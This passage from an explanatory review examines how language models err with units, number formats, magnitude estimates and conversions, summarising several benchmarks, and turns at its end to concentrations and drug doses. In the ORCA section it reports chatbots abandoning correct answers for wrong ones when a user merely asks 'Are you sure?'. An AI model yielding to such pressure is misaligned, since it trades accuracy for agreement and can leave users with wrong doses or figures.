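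The paper measures the closeness of a comparison by what it calls the quantity margin. If the numerals are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units on a common scale, then

$$\text{margin} = \log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

A positive margin means the first quantity is larger, and zero means the two are equal. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute +1.96 and the units −2, giving a margin of −0.04.

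All seven models did well when the margin was far from zero and much worse when it was near zero. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be the hardest, and metric lengths were generally easier than imperial ones. Spelling out "centimeter" instead of writing "cm" tended to help a little.

#### What predicts the answers

The drop near zero doesn't reveal how the models compare quantities, because a model that converted both quantities but did so imprecisely would show it too. Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted surrogate models, simple linear formulas that predict how strongly a language model prefers one answer to the other. They gave each surrogate different information and tested it on 5,000 new comparisons. These are the results for the smallest Qwen3 base model on metric lengths, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average:

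| Information given to the surrogate | All comparisons | Nearly equal quantities |
|---|---|---|
| The margin, which determines the right answer | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both quantities converted to a common unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| The exact difference between the numerals and between the units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Two quantities are "nearly equal" here if their margin is within 0.2 of zero, meaning one is at most about 1.6 times the other. In that range, two crude facts predict most of the model's preference, and the converted quantities predict almost none of it.

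The third row matters for interpreting the fourth because the exact differences between numerals and between units add up to the margin, so a model that used them precisely would always be right. A model can therefore keep numerals and units apart without making mistakes. The errors seem to come from using the two differences coarsely, as if it mattered which numeral and which unit was larger but not by how much.

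The pattern held in the other models, though its strength varied. In six of them, the two crude facts accounted for 35% to 54% of the variation that the margin left unexplained, while the converted quantities accounted for at most about 2%. In one of the five sets of units, the crude facts accounted for only 14%.

#### Changing the answer from inside

A surrogate shows only a correlation, so Sasaki and colleagues also intervened in the models' internal states. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which part of the internal state corresponds to a chosen variable. In each test, they took one comparison and replaced two parts of its internal state: the part for the numeral difference came from a second comparison, and the part for the unit difference came from a third. They then checked whether the model gave the answer that the two new differences implied.

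In the smallest Qwen3 base model, agreement was 88% to 96% across the layers and training runs the paper lists, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, by which point the model has all the information it needs. Interventions on the converted quantities also did better than chance, so the model represents them to some extent, but these interventions steered its answers less well.

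These results make it unlikely that models answer by exact conversion alone, but they don't identify the computation that models do use. The paper acknowledges this and notes that its experiments covered single comparisons with short answers. The interventions show that differences between numerals and between units affect the answer, but the evidence that models use those differences coarsely comes mainly from the surrogates.

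#### Where this predicts failure

If two quantities are nearly equal but have very different units, the larger numeral must belong to the smaller unit. The two cues then point in opposite directions and almost cancel, which is where the models fail most:

| Comparison | Numerals favour | Units favour | Margin | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm | cm, by 1,135 times | cm, by 10 times | 4.06 | Easy |
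| 500 mg and 2 g | mg, by 250 times | g, by 1,000 times | −0.60 | Moderate |
| 110 cm and 1.2 m | cm, by 92 times | m, by 100 times | −0.04 | Hard |
| 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm | mm, by 10.1 times | cm, by 10 times | −0.004 | Hard |

The obvious danger for an agent is a limit written in a different unit from the value it has to check. Suppose a pump's limit is 1 mL per minute and the agent must decide whether 1,050 microlitres per minute is allowed. The margin is only 0.02, which is in the range where these models did worst when they answered immediately. The study didn't test volumes or flow rates, so applying its findings to this example is an extrapolation.

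The same reasoning suggests that a model should easily spot thousandfold errors, because their margins are around 3, but only if it makes the comparison. The boards question did not ask Mistral Small 4 to compare 3,630 metres with the length of a board.

### When a model has to estimate the amount

When an instruction leaves out a number, an agent has to decide what a normal amount would be. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this ability with Fermi problems, questions whose answers people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a conference consumed. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eleven of them below 15 billion, gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions.

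A single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on only 12% to 34% of questions, depending on the model, and was wrong by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%.

The errors also had a direction. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their estimates bunched towards the middle. The trend for each model is roughly

$$\log_{10}(\text{error factor}) \approx b\,(\log_{10} y - 6.3)$$

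where $y$ is the true value and $b$ lies between −0.21 and −0.48. Errors typically changed sign at about $10^{6.3}$, or two million. With $b = -0.3$, a true value of a thousand would come out almost ten times too high, and a true value of a billion about six times too low. The crossing point is probably not a fixed property of language models. It was similar on a second large set of questions but only about 800 on a small set about objects in containers, although 15 questions are too few for a precise figure.

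One plausible reason for the compression is that a model with little information about a question gives a middling number. But compression can't explain every badly scaled guess. The agent that simulated a normal cell with far too little zinc erred in the opposite direction, since compression would have made such a small number larger.

#### Why more answers didn't help

Averaging many estimates works well for people when their errors are independent and cancel out. Fortuna and Bertalanič separated the errors that can cancel from those that can't. For the average of $N$ independent answers from one model, working with logarithms,

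$$\text{expected squared error} = \mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $A$ measures how much its average error varies from question to question, and $B$ measures how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Averaging more answers reduces only the last term. In the typical model, $A$ made up 91% of $A + B$, so averaging could remove very little of the error.

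Teams of thirty answers therefore reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had also been unbiased, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Combining different models helped more, but the gain was still small. Five models of similar accuracy did 6.6% better together than their separate teams did on average, but not detectably better than the best of the five. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, even after the researchers removed the compression trend. Compression accounted for only about 17% of $A$, so most of the shared error has another source, perhaps similar training text or features of the questions.

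When five copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their estimates fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. A user who took that agreement as confirmation would be making the same mistake as the crew of Flight 143, who trusted their figures because they matched.

Better arithmetic didn't solve the problem either. In one test, models listed the factors for an estimate and software multiplied them. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, apparently because the models chose bad factors and multiplying them compounded the errors.

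The study left out closed models and reasoning models, switched off the reasoning modes of the models it tested, and limited the length of their answers. Its results therefore can't show how strongly frontier models compress their estimates, or whether those models make the same errors.

### Unfamiliar ways of writing numbers

The way a number is written can affect how well a model handles it. Reddy and colleagues rewrote the digits of 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, without changing the calculations. Accuracy fell on average by between about 66% and 87% in four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

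The models could usually read the unfamiliar digits. When asked only to translate numbers into the familiar digits 0 to 9, they were right 77% to 92% of the time on average. They had more trouble calculating with the unfamiliar digits. Telling a model the script's name made no noticeable difference, but giving it a list matching each unfamiliar digit to its familiar equivalent helped more than any other prompt.

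Changing only the punctuation did less damage. When the models could answer in any format, most handled commas, full stops, spaces and apostrophes in unfamiliar places fairly well. They did worse when they had to answer in the question's format. Accuracy was highest for the American and British style, as in 922,436.38, and lowest for the style that swaps the comma and full stop, as in 922.436,38. With the other factors in the analysis held constant, the swap reduced the odds of a correct answer to about a tenth of what they were.

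The training text is a likely cause. In samples from four large collections, the American and British style made up 63% of formatted numbers and the swapped style less than 7%. Many of the character patterns that resembled the swapped style were IP addresses, which also separate groups of digits with full stops. Reddy and colleagues think this overlap confuses the models, which is the same kind of interference as in the rival explanation of 9.11.

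Tokenisation still plays a part, since accuracy fell as the number of tokens per digit rose. But giving each digit its own token evidently doesn't solve the problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro receives numbers that way and did consistently badly on formatted ones. Sasaki and colleagues also found that the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models had the same difficulty with nearly equal quantities, although the two families split numbers into tokens differently.

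Two worked examples in the prompt raised performance on the formatted problems by 20% to 60%, whereas stating which mark was the decimal point had almost no effect. One line of instructions may therefore not be enough to prevent these errors. However, the experiments didn't allow written reasoning or tools, either of which might have changed the result.

### The units a model falls back on

Models default to particular units as well as particular formats. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Aya families with questions about national income, food prices and distances between cities. When the question didn't specify a unit, the models generally used the customary one for the subject. They always gave American food prices per pound and other food prices per kilogram. Distances in Germany, Russia,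 China and Japan were always in kilometres, but American distances were in miles only 73% of the time. For national income, the models used US dollars 80% of the time.

When a question omits the unit, its subject can therefore determine which unit the model assumes, and a particular instrument or program may expect a different one.

The researchers then asked for the same facts in specified units. Their score starts at 100 and falls by one point for each percentage point of average error. The default unit gave the best score in 28 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but only 29 on the same prices per pound. Its distance score fell only slightly, from 75 in kilometres to about 71 in miles. Matching the question's language to the unit didn't solve the problem. When asked in Korean, the same model still scored 38 points lower for incomes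 in Korean won than in dollars.

To answer a question in an unusual unit, a model must recall the fact and the conversion factor, then do the arithmetic. Bui and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought, in which the model explains before answering, would help. The table shows the change in score from the default unit, averaged over the alternative units. Some of these are obscure, such as the Thai wa, so a user who only switches between kilometres and miles should expect smaller losses.

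| Question and default unit | Large models, direct answer | Large models, chain of thought | Small models, direct answer | Small models, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income, US dollars | −72% | +1% | −77% | −44% |
| Food prices, kilograms | −59% | −8% | −33% | −14% |
| US food prices, pounds | −29% | −9% | −34% | −33% |
| Distances, kilometres | −58% | −4% | −64% | −42% |
| US distances, miles | −73% | −8% | −74% | −50% |

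Writing out the steps recovered most of the lost accuracy in the large models (70 billion parameters or more). The small models improved much less, and hardly at all on American food prices. This suggests that the large models had the facts and conversion factors but often failed to combine them when answering directly. The scores measure only the size of each error, so they don't show how often a model gave the number for its default unit without converting it.

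Using a chain of thought as a repair raised the cost of a query by between 185% and 302% for the large models, because the answers were longer. The models also kept returning to their defaults. In 91% of the currency questions, they started from US dollars in their reasoning and converted from there.

Models trained to reason before answering now write such steps without being asked. Sasaki and colleagues give examples from a small reasoning version of Qwen3. Comparing 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, the model converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as longer. These examples are illustrations, not a measure of accuracy. Written steps help only if the conversion is right, because a model can carry a wrong conversion through to its answer, as GPT-4o mini did.

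## How often do models get conversions and magnitudes wrong?

Published results vary widely. In one test, a model got about half of its unit conversions wrong. In another, researchers sorted more than a thousand wrong answers by cause and attributed none to units. Models improved between the two tests, but much of the difference also comes from the choice of questions and the rules for labelling mistakes.

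### Early measurements

*Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces DimEval, a test that includes multiple-choice questions about converting units. GPT-4's F1 score on these questions was 52.7%. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of all the questions it answers correctly, so declining to answer lowers the score. GPT models often declined when they were unsure, and GPT-4's precision alone was higher, at 64.5%. Both figures probably rest on few questions, because GPT-4's precision on every multiple-choice task is a multiple of 1/45. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, scored over 95% after the researchers trained it on the same kinds of task, so models can learn these conversions.

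Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *NUMCoT*, tested seven models on 18 common units of length, time, weight and money. The questions ranged from turning 856 grams into milligrams to adding 81 days to a total of 4 days and 387 hours. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 48% of the English questions right when it answered directly and 77% when prompted to think step by step. The paper attributes most errors to conversion ratios that the models failed to recognise, such as the ten centimetres in a decimetre. But when the prompt already included worked examples, adding the necessary ratios lowered ChatGPT's score from 80% to 76%. The fall may be noise, because each question was asked only once, but the score should have risen if the model had only forgotten the ratios.

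### The ORCA benchmark

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent test, put 500 everyday questions to five chatbots in October 2025. It comes from Omni Calculator, an online calculator company that employs most of the authors and stands to gain if people conclude that chatbots can't be trusted with numbers.

Each question matched one of the company's calculators, whose output served as the correct answer. One question asked for the balance of a $50,000 deposit after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. There were 146 questions on physics, 103 on mathematics and 60 on health. Only five were in the conversion category, though some questions in other categories also mixed kilograms with pounds or gave heights in feet. The researchers tested free-to-use models through the AI companies' ordinary chat interfaces.

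*ORCA* now has a third edition, from 2026, which also tested free versions. Entrepreneur's *The Test Every Business Should Run Before Letting AI Calculate Prices*, an opinion piece that promotes an Omni Calculator product, gives three of its results:

| Chatbot | Correct in 2025 | Correct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 63.0% (2.5 Flash) | Not given |
| Grok | 62.8% (4) | 70.4% (4.20) |
| DeepSeek | 52.0% (V3.2) | Not given |
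| ChatGPT | 49.4% (5) | 48.4% (5.3) |
| Claude | 45.2% (Sonnet 4.5) | 53.2% (Sonnet 4.6) |

The article gives a range of 48.4% to 70.4%. It doesn't report whether the questions stayed the same, so the changes may not measure progress. Free versions are also often weaker than paid ones, so the scores are limited evidence of how well the strongest models of either year performed.

In 2025 the models did worst in the subjects closest to laboratory work. They scored between 27% and 44% on physics questions, and DeepSeek got 10.5% of the biology and chemistry questions right. The models also tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between any two models' results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, where 1 would mean they failed on exactly the same ones. A second model would therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes and repeat others.

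#### What the models got wrong

Before marking an answer, the researchers converted it to the calculator's unit, so a model could answer in kilojoules where the calculator used kilowatt-hours. The number then had to match the calculator's display exactly after rounding. They sorted the wrong answers as follows, with examples from the paper:

| Type of error | Share of errors | Example | Error factor in the example |
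|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% | Body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9 | 0.997 |
| Calculation | 33.4% | Lottery odds of 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521 | 1.3 |
| Wrong formula or method | 13.4% | Area of a six-pointed star, 21.65 cm² instead of 129.9 cm² | 0.17 |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% | Adult weight of a puppy, 26.32 lb instead of 57.32 lb | 0.46 |
| Wrong parameters | 4.7% | Power lost in a resistor, 294 mW instead of 42 mW | 7 |
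| Incomplete answer, refusal or invented data | 2.0% | | |
| Unit error | 0.0% | | |

The five accuracy scores imply about 1,140 wrong answers. Even one unit error among them would have appeared as 0.1%, so the researchers evidently found none.

There were still magnitude errors, as the star, puppy and resistor answers are all wrong by more than a factor of two. In the resistor question, Claude took 5 milliamps as the current through each of seven lights, when it was the current through the whole circuit. This made the power seven times too high, even though all the units were right.

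The strict marking also penalizes small errors, such as 0.3%, that someone setting up a pump can usually ignore. If answers with only rounding errors counted as correct, the average accuracy in 2025 would rise from 54% to about 70%.

#### When a user asks "Are you sure?"

Entrepreneur reports that in the 2026 edition, Claude and ChatGPT changed a correct answer to a wrong one 60% to 65% of the time when a user asked, "Are you sure?" The question adds no information, but someone who asked it to check a correct dose would more often than not end up with an incorrect one.

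The article doesn't report the number of conversations or how often the question led a model to correct a wrong answer. A model that changes most of its answers when questioned would presumably correct some mistakes too, so the overall effect on accuracy is unknown.

In 2025, after some wrong answers, Herambourg and colleagues tried a more forceful follow-up in which they told the model the solution and asked it to calculate again. They left these follow-ups out of the scores. In their printed example, they told the model that x is −1.629 for the equations 5x + 3y = 1 and 6x + 5y = 5. The correct value is −1.43, so a model that accepted theirs would have given another wrong answer.

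### The study that found 35.7%

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*. They mainly wanted to build an agent that works through MATLAB, an engineering program. To choose test problems for it, they first looked at where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed on *SciBench* (2023), a collection of college-level mathematics, physics and chemistry problems.

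GPT-5.2 answered 437 of the 580 problems correctly, or about 75%. Graduate students in physics and applied mathematics attributed 52.9% of its failures to faulty reasoning, 10.0% to imprecision and 1.4% to a wrong sign. The remaining 35.7% were "scale mismatches", in which the model's answer differed from the reference answer by more than a factor of 100. The paper interprets these as a sign of systematic mistakes with units or powers of ten.

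The 35.7% is a share of GPT-5.2's wrong answers, and most of its answers were right. It is less clear how many wrong answers the students sorted. GPT-5.2 got 143 of the 580 problems wrong, but no whole-number counts out of 143 give the four percentages. Counts of 37, 7, 1 and 25 out of 70 fit them exactly. Twenty-five scale mismatches would be about 4% of all 580 problems. If 35.7% of all 143 failures were scale mismatches, there would be 51, or about 9% of all problems.

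Even that range depends on the labels, and the paper's own example of a scale mismatch is a poor one. Someone throws a ball upwards at 20 metres per second, and the model has to say when it comes back to the ground. The reference answer is 0.68 seconds and the model's answer was 4.04 seconds. This is a factor of six, far below the threshold of 100. The paper explains that the model used the Moon's gravity, 1.63 m/s², instead of the Earth's. But the time is

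$$t = \frac{2v}{g} = \frac{2 \times 20}{9.8} \approx 4.1\ \text{s}$$

With the Moon's gravity, the answer would be 24.5 seconds. For the problem as the paper prints it, the model's answer was almost exactly right and the reference answer was wrong.

The students did catch other mistakes in the reference answers, including a probability of 0.9 that should have been 0.4. At least two of them labelled each case, and their labels mostly matched before they discussed their differences. But matching labels can still be wrong, and the ball case was published as a unit conversion error.

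### Why one study found none and the other a third

The two studies used different versions of ChatGPT, which may account for some of the gap. Their labelling rules, the units specified in their questions and the difficulty of the calculations could also explain it.

#### The labelling rules

*ORCA* lists "unit or rounding error" as a single class, but its example, a force of 0.003839 newtons where the answer was 0.003827, is plainly a rounding error. The results split the class in two, with 34.7% for rounding and nothing for units. The paper also puts some unit mistakes in other classes. Its example of a wrong assumption is a model that uses the gas constant without converting the temperature to kelvins, which many people would call a unit conversion error.

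Suppose a model makes that mistake when it calculates the pressure of one mole of gas in a 10-litre vessel at 2 °C. The formula is

$$p = \frac{nRT}{V}$$

where *n* is the amount of gas, *R* is the gas constant (8.314), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *V* is the volume in cubic metres. With the correct temperature of 275.15 kelvins, the pressure is 229 kilopascals. If the model puts in 2 instead, it gets 1.66 kilopascals, which is 138 times too low. In *ORCA* this would be a wrong assumption. Under the hundredfold rule of Zhang and colleagues it would be a scale mismatch.

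At 25 °C, the same mistake makes the pressure only 12 times too low, so it no longer counts as a scale mismatch.

A third rule comes from Yeh and colleagues, who count a wrong answer as a unit conversion error if it is within 5% of a power of ten times the right one. Their example is a model that said training a language model takes 5,439 litres of water, when the answer was 5,439,000. Applied to the same set of mistakes, the three schemes often disagree:

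| Mistake | Error factor | *ORCA*'s classes | Hundredfold rule | Power-of-ten rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas at 2 °C, not converted to kelvins | 0.007 | Wrong assumption | Scale mismatch | Not a unit error |
| Gas at 25 °C, not converted to kelvins | 0.08 | Wrong assumption | Not a scale mismatch | Not a unit error |
| 5,439 litres instead of 5,439,000 | 0.001 | Unit error | Scale mismatch | Unit error |
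| Boards measuring 3,630 m instead of 36.3 m | 100 | Unit error | Not a scale mismatch | Unit error |
| 150 pounds entered as 150 kilograms | 2.2 | Unit error | Not a scale mismatch | Not a unit error |

The hundredfold rule doesn't cover the boards because they are wrong by a factor of exactly 100, and the rule applies only to larger errors. Neither numerical rule would cover the syringe pump that ran 17 times too slowly, or any confusion of minutes with hours, which gives a factor of 60.

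The size threshold for counting an error can make a large difference to the total. Atta-Duncan asked Mistral Small 4 a thousand questions that required a unit conversion, and it got 301 wrong. Of these, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. A rule that counted only errors greater than a factor of 100 would include just the last 99 of these 265.

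Numerical rules can also flag unit errors that aren't there. *ORCA*'s question about the puppy gave its weight at six weeks as 3 kg, and the calculator's formula gives an adult weight of 26 kg, or 57.32 lb. DeepSeek answered 26.32 lb, so anyone comparing the numbers would suspect that it had calculated the weight in kilograms and labelled it "lb". According to Herambourg and colleagues, it had instead assumed that a puppy of that age has a quarter of its adult weight, which also leads to about 26 lb. A reader could tell the two mistakes apart only by checking the model's working.

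#### The units in the question

When a question doesn't specify the unit of the answer, a correct answer may look like a huge error. *ORCA* largely avoided this problem because its questions often named the unit, as in "in mW", and the researchers accepted equivalent answers in other units.

Zhang and colleagues found that some *SciBench* problems don't specify their units clearly, including one whose answer could be either 27 or 113 kilojoules per mole. Those two numbers differ by a factor of 4.19, almost exactly the number of joules in a calorie.

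The paper's numerical example of a scale mismatch may be a similar case. The model's answer is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the reference answer is 2.6, with no units given for either. They differ by a factor of ten billion, which is the number of ångströms in a metre. Chemists often measure the distances between atoms in ångströms, so the two numbers could be the same length. If some of the other scale mismatches were like this, the model answered those questions correctly but in a different unit from the answer key. The students who reviewed the cases should have noticed this, but they also missed the problem in the ball example.

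Formatting can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. When Atta-Duncan asked for answers in scientific notation, a strict automatic marker accepted only 0.5% of Mistral Small 4's answers. After a fixed rule rewrote them in the expected format, 99.6% were right.

Stating the unit doesn't prevent every error, though, since the question about the boards did ask for metres.

#### The difficulty of the calculation

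Many *SciBench* problems take several steps, and those in quantum chemistry involve constants as small as 10⁻³⁴. Both give a model more chances to get a power of ten wrong. Most *ORCA* questions need only the formula behind a single online calculator.

The models in *NUMCoT* became less accurate as the conversions got longer. Huang and colleagues rewrote two sets of Chinese school problems with more varied units, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 57% on one set and from 65% to 35% on the other. The rewritten problems needed more steps as well as more conversions, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

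Difficulty can't be the only cause, because Mistral Small 4 failed on very simple sums. GPT-5.2 got 75% on college science and ChatGPT-5 got 49% on everyday questions, but these scores can't be used as further evidence because the two tests marked answers differently. Zhang and colleagues accepted answers within 5%, so 112.24 metres counted as correct when the reference answer was 108, whereas *ORCA* would have marked it wrong.

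The labelling rules are the best supported of the three explanations, because examples in the papers show the same mistake under different labels. The other two are plausible, but testing them would require one model to answer both sets of questions and people to read its working and apply one set of labels, which neither study did.

A test can also show a low share of unit errors because many of its tasks don't involve units. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which sorts model failures across many benchmarks, puts the prevalence of unit conversion errors at 1.82%. Those benchmarks include medical conversations and tests of following instructions, many of which require no conversion. A laboratory agent that often converts units could have a very different rate.

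### What calculators and code change

In *ORCA*, rounding and calculation errors made up 68% of the wrong answers. A calculator that removed all of them would raise the models' average accuracy from 54% to at most about 85%. About one answer in seven would still be wrong because the model had chosen the wrong formula, assumption or input.

Measured gains have been smaller and less consistent. When Huang and colleagues connected GPT-4 to WolframAlpha, an online calculation engine that also converts units, the model's precision on conversion questions rose from 64% to 73%, which may be only four more correct answers. On school problems with ordinary units, its accuracy rose from 78% to 84% on one set and from 65% to 67% on the other. With more varied units, its accuracy fell from 57% to 55% on the first set and rose from 35% to 44% on the second. The researchers thought the connection between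 the model and the tool was still immature and that WolframAlpha recognised too few units.

The more recent results of Zhang and colleagues are just as uneven. They selected 107 *SciBench* problems, with an emphasis on hard ones, and gave them to each model in three ways. The model either answered in text alone, wrote and ran Python code with up to five attempts, or worked through their MATLAB agent, which watches a simulation as it runs and can stop it to fix a problem:

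| Model | Text alone | With code | With the MATLAB agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.7% | 48.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.9% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9% | 41.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.0% | 55.1% | 52.3% |

Code nearly doubled the score of Alibaba's Qwen3 but cost Claude Opus 4.5 twelve problems. For GPT-5.2 it gained five. (The paper's text gives GPT-5.2 only 34.6% with code, but two of its tables give 49.5%.)

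The scores by subject help explain this pattern. With code, GPT-5.2 improved from 75% to 81% in mathematics and from 26% to 38% in physics, but fell from 34% to 28% in chemistry. Claude Opus 4.5 gained slightly in mathematics but fell from 56% to 34% in chemistry. With the MATLAB agent, it rose from 58% to 92% in mathematics but reached only 44% in chemistry. Each subject had only a few dozen problems, so small differences mean little. Still, the most reliable gains came in mathematics, where units matter least. *SciBench* warned in 2023 that prompting models to use external tools could weaken their other problem-solving skills.

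Zhang and colleagues argue that tools can fix scale mismatches, but they report accuracy by subject rather than by type of error, so their results don't show whether this is true. Wang and colleagues counted errors by type in their clinical test and found that code removed most of the arithmetic errors but few of the unit conversion errors.

That difference makes sense, because an ordinary calculator takes numbers without their units. If a model enters 8.314 × 2 ÷ 0.010 for the gas at 2 °C, without converting the temperature to kelvin, the calculator will do the arithmetic correctly but return the wrong pressure. A calculator prevents multiplication and rounding errors, but the model still has to choose what to multiply.

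An agent also has to decide which result to report. In one collision problem, the MATLAB agent repaired several errors in its code and then answered 2.414. The correct answer was 5.828, the square of that number, so the agent had calculated one quantity accurately and reported it in place of another. Entrepreneur describes a similar mistake by a car dealer's chatbot, which offered a customer 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for his car. The chatbot had mistakenly received that figure, which was the amount he still owed on his loan. The figure was exact and in the right currency, so using a calculator would not have prevented the mistake.

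A calculator built for one task can remove more errors than general-purpose code because it already contains the right formula and constants. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which such calculators were more accurate than a code interpreter. A model can still pick the wrong calculator, or enter a weight in pounds when the calculator needs kilograms. The paper also cites a study in which most errors in choosing a calculator came from misunderstanding the case.

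Using more tokens doesn't always improve the result either. On a set of multi-step tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that writing code used 6.3 times as many tokens as answering directly but had a lower average score (44 versus 53). The MATLAB agent used 10.6 times as many and scored 62.

All these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how many unit errors a leading model of late 2026 makes when writing code. Older test sets may no longer be able to measure this either. According to the subtitle of *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), expert regrading revealed "broken evaluations" and leading benchmarks close to saturation, the point at which models get nearly everything right. As a benchmark nears saturation, a growing share of the apparent errors will be faults in the answer key, as with the ball that should have landed after 0.68 seconds.

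## What goes wrong with concentrations, dilutions and doses?

The answer to a benchmark question is usually a number, but an agent that prepares a solution or a dose must also turn that number into a volume of liquid. To do this it needs the concentration, which is how much of a substance a given volume contains. A concentration has one unit for the substance and another for the liquid, and a mistake in either changes the result. If a solution is ten times stronger, the same dose takes a tenth as much liquid.

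### Ways of writing a concentration

The same concentration can appear on a label in several forms. The most direct is mass per volume, such as 1 mg/mL. Molarity is the number of moles per litre, where a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules. A percentage on an injectable medicine usually means grams per 100 mL, so 1% is 10 mg/mL. A ratio such as 1:1,000 means one gram in 1,000 mL.

Medicines for resuscitation often carry ratios, according to Ghazal, Haq and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Videos for Teaching Pharmaceutical Calculations to Pharmacy Students*. Their example is adrenaline 1:1,000. Adrenaline also comes in a weaker solution, 1:10,000:

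| Ratio | Mass per volume | Percentage | Molarity | Volume containing 0.3 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1,000 | 1 mg/mL | 0.1% | 5.5 mmol/L | 0.3 mL |
| 1:10,000 | 0.1 mg/mL | 0.01% | 0.55 mmol/L | 3 mL |

Suppose a patient needs 0.3 mg of a drug that comes in two strengths, 1:1,000 (1 mg/mL) and 1:10,000 (0.1 mg/mL). The correct volume is 0.3 mL of the stronger solution or 3 mL of the weaker one. Drawing 0.3 mL of the weaker solution gives only 0.03 mg, an error factor of 0.1, while drawing 3 mL of the stronger solution gives 3 mg, an error factor of 10. The two ratios differ by a single zero, and the one with the larger number is the weaker solution.

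Doctors find these conversions hard too. Ghazal and colleagues cite a study in which half of 150 junior doctors failed to convert correctly between the different forms. They also cite a survey of Welsh hospitals that found overdoses of up to 1,000 times the right amount. Staff had confused micrograms, milligrams and grams, or had confused milligrams with milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The size of the second kind of error depends on the patient's weight. If a nurse reads "10 mg" as "10 mg/kg", a child who weighs 20 kg gets 20 times too much.

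Percentages and molarities also leave out information that the reader needs. "70% ethanol" usually means 70 mL of ethanol in 100 mL of solution, which is about 55 g. An agent that takes it to mean 70 g per 100 mL will make the solution about a quarter too strong. To prepare a given molarity, the agent has to know the exact form of the substance. A litre of copper sulphate solution at 0.1 moles per litre needs 16 g of the dry white powder but 25 g of the blue crystals, because the crystals contain water. If the agent weighs out crystals using the figure for the powder, the solution will have only 64% of the intended strength, although every unit is correct.

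### Diluting a stock solution

Laboratories and pharmacies often keep a strong stock solution and dilute it when they need a weaker one. Adding water doesn't change the amount of dissolved substance, so

$$C_1V_1 = C_2V_2$$

where $C_1$ is the concentration of the stock, $V_1$ is the volume of stock to use, and $C_2$ and $V_2$ are the concentration and volume of the finished solution. To make a litre of 0.1% cleaning solution from 5% household bleach, for example,

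$$V_1 = \frac{C_2V_2}{C_1} = \frac{0.1 \times 1000\ \text{mL}}{5} = 20\ \text{mL}$$

and water makes up the other 980 mL.

The formula works with any unit of concentration as long as both concentrations use the same one. A recipe might give the target as 1 mg/mL, which is 0.1%. If an agent puts the 1 into the formula with the 5 from the bottle's 5% label, the answer is 200 mL of bleach, ten times too much.

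Another common mistake is to treat $V_2$ as the volume of water to add. This hardly matters with the bleach, because mixing 20 mL with a full litre of water makes the solution only 2% too weak. The error is much larger when the stock is diluted only slightly. Halving the strength of 100 mL of stock takes 100 mL of water. Adding 200 mL instead reduces the strength to a third of the original, which is 67% of the intended strength.

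Powders complicate this further because they take up space. Ghazal and colleagues describe a bottle of the antibiotic amoxicillin that needs 86 mL of water to make 100 mL of medicine, with 125 mg in every 5 mL. Someone who adds 100 mL of water gets 114 mL of medicine, and each 5 mL dose contains 12% too little amoxicillin. The researchers asked pharmacy students to rank ten kinds of calculation by difficulty, and this kind ranked hardest.

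### How often nurses get doses wrong

A model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors* (Martínez-Serrano, Ruiz-Rojo et al., 2026) measured how accurately 105 nurses at six Spanish hospitals prepared drugs during a simulated resuscitation. The patient was a manikin representing an 8 kg one-year-old. Each nurse gave five doses while wearing a head-mounted camera that recorded their actions. About half used PEDIDOSIS, a phone app that takes the child's weight and displays how much to draw up and how far to dilute it. The others used conventional methods, for example printed tables, a calculator or no aid.

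Some of the doses were much harder to work out than others. The adrenaline dose was 0.01 mg per kilogram, which is 0.08 mg for this child, or 0.8 mL of the 1:10,000 solution. Noradrenaline had to run continuously at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. That is

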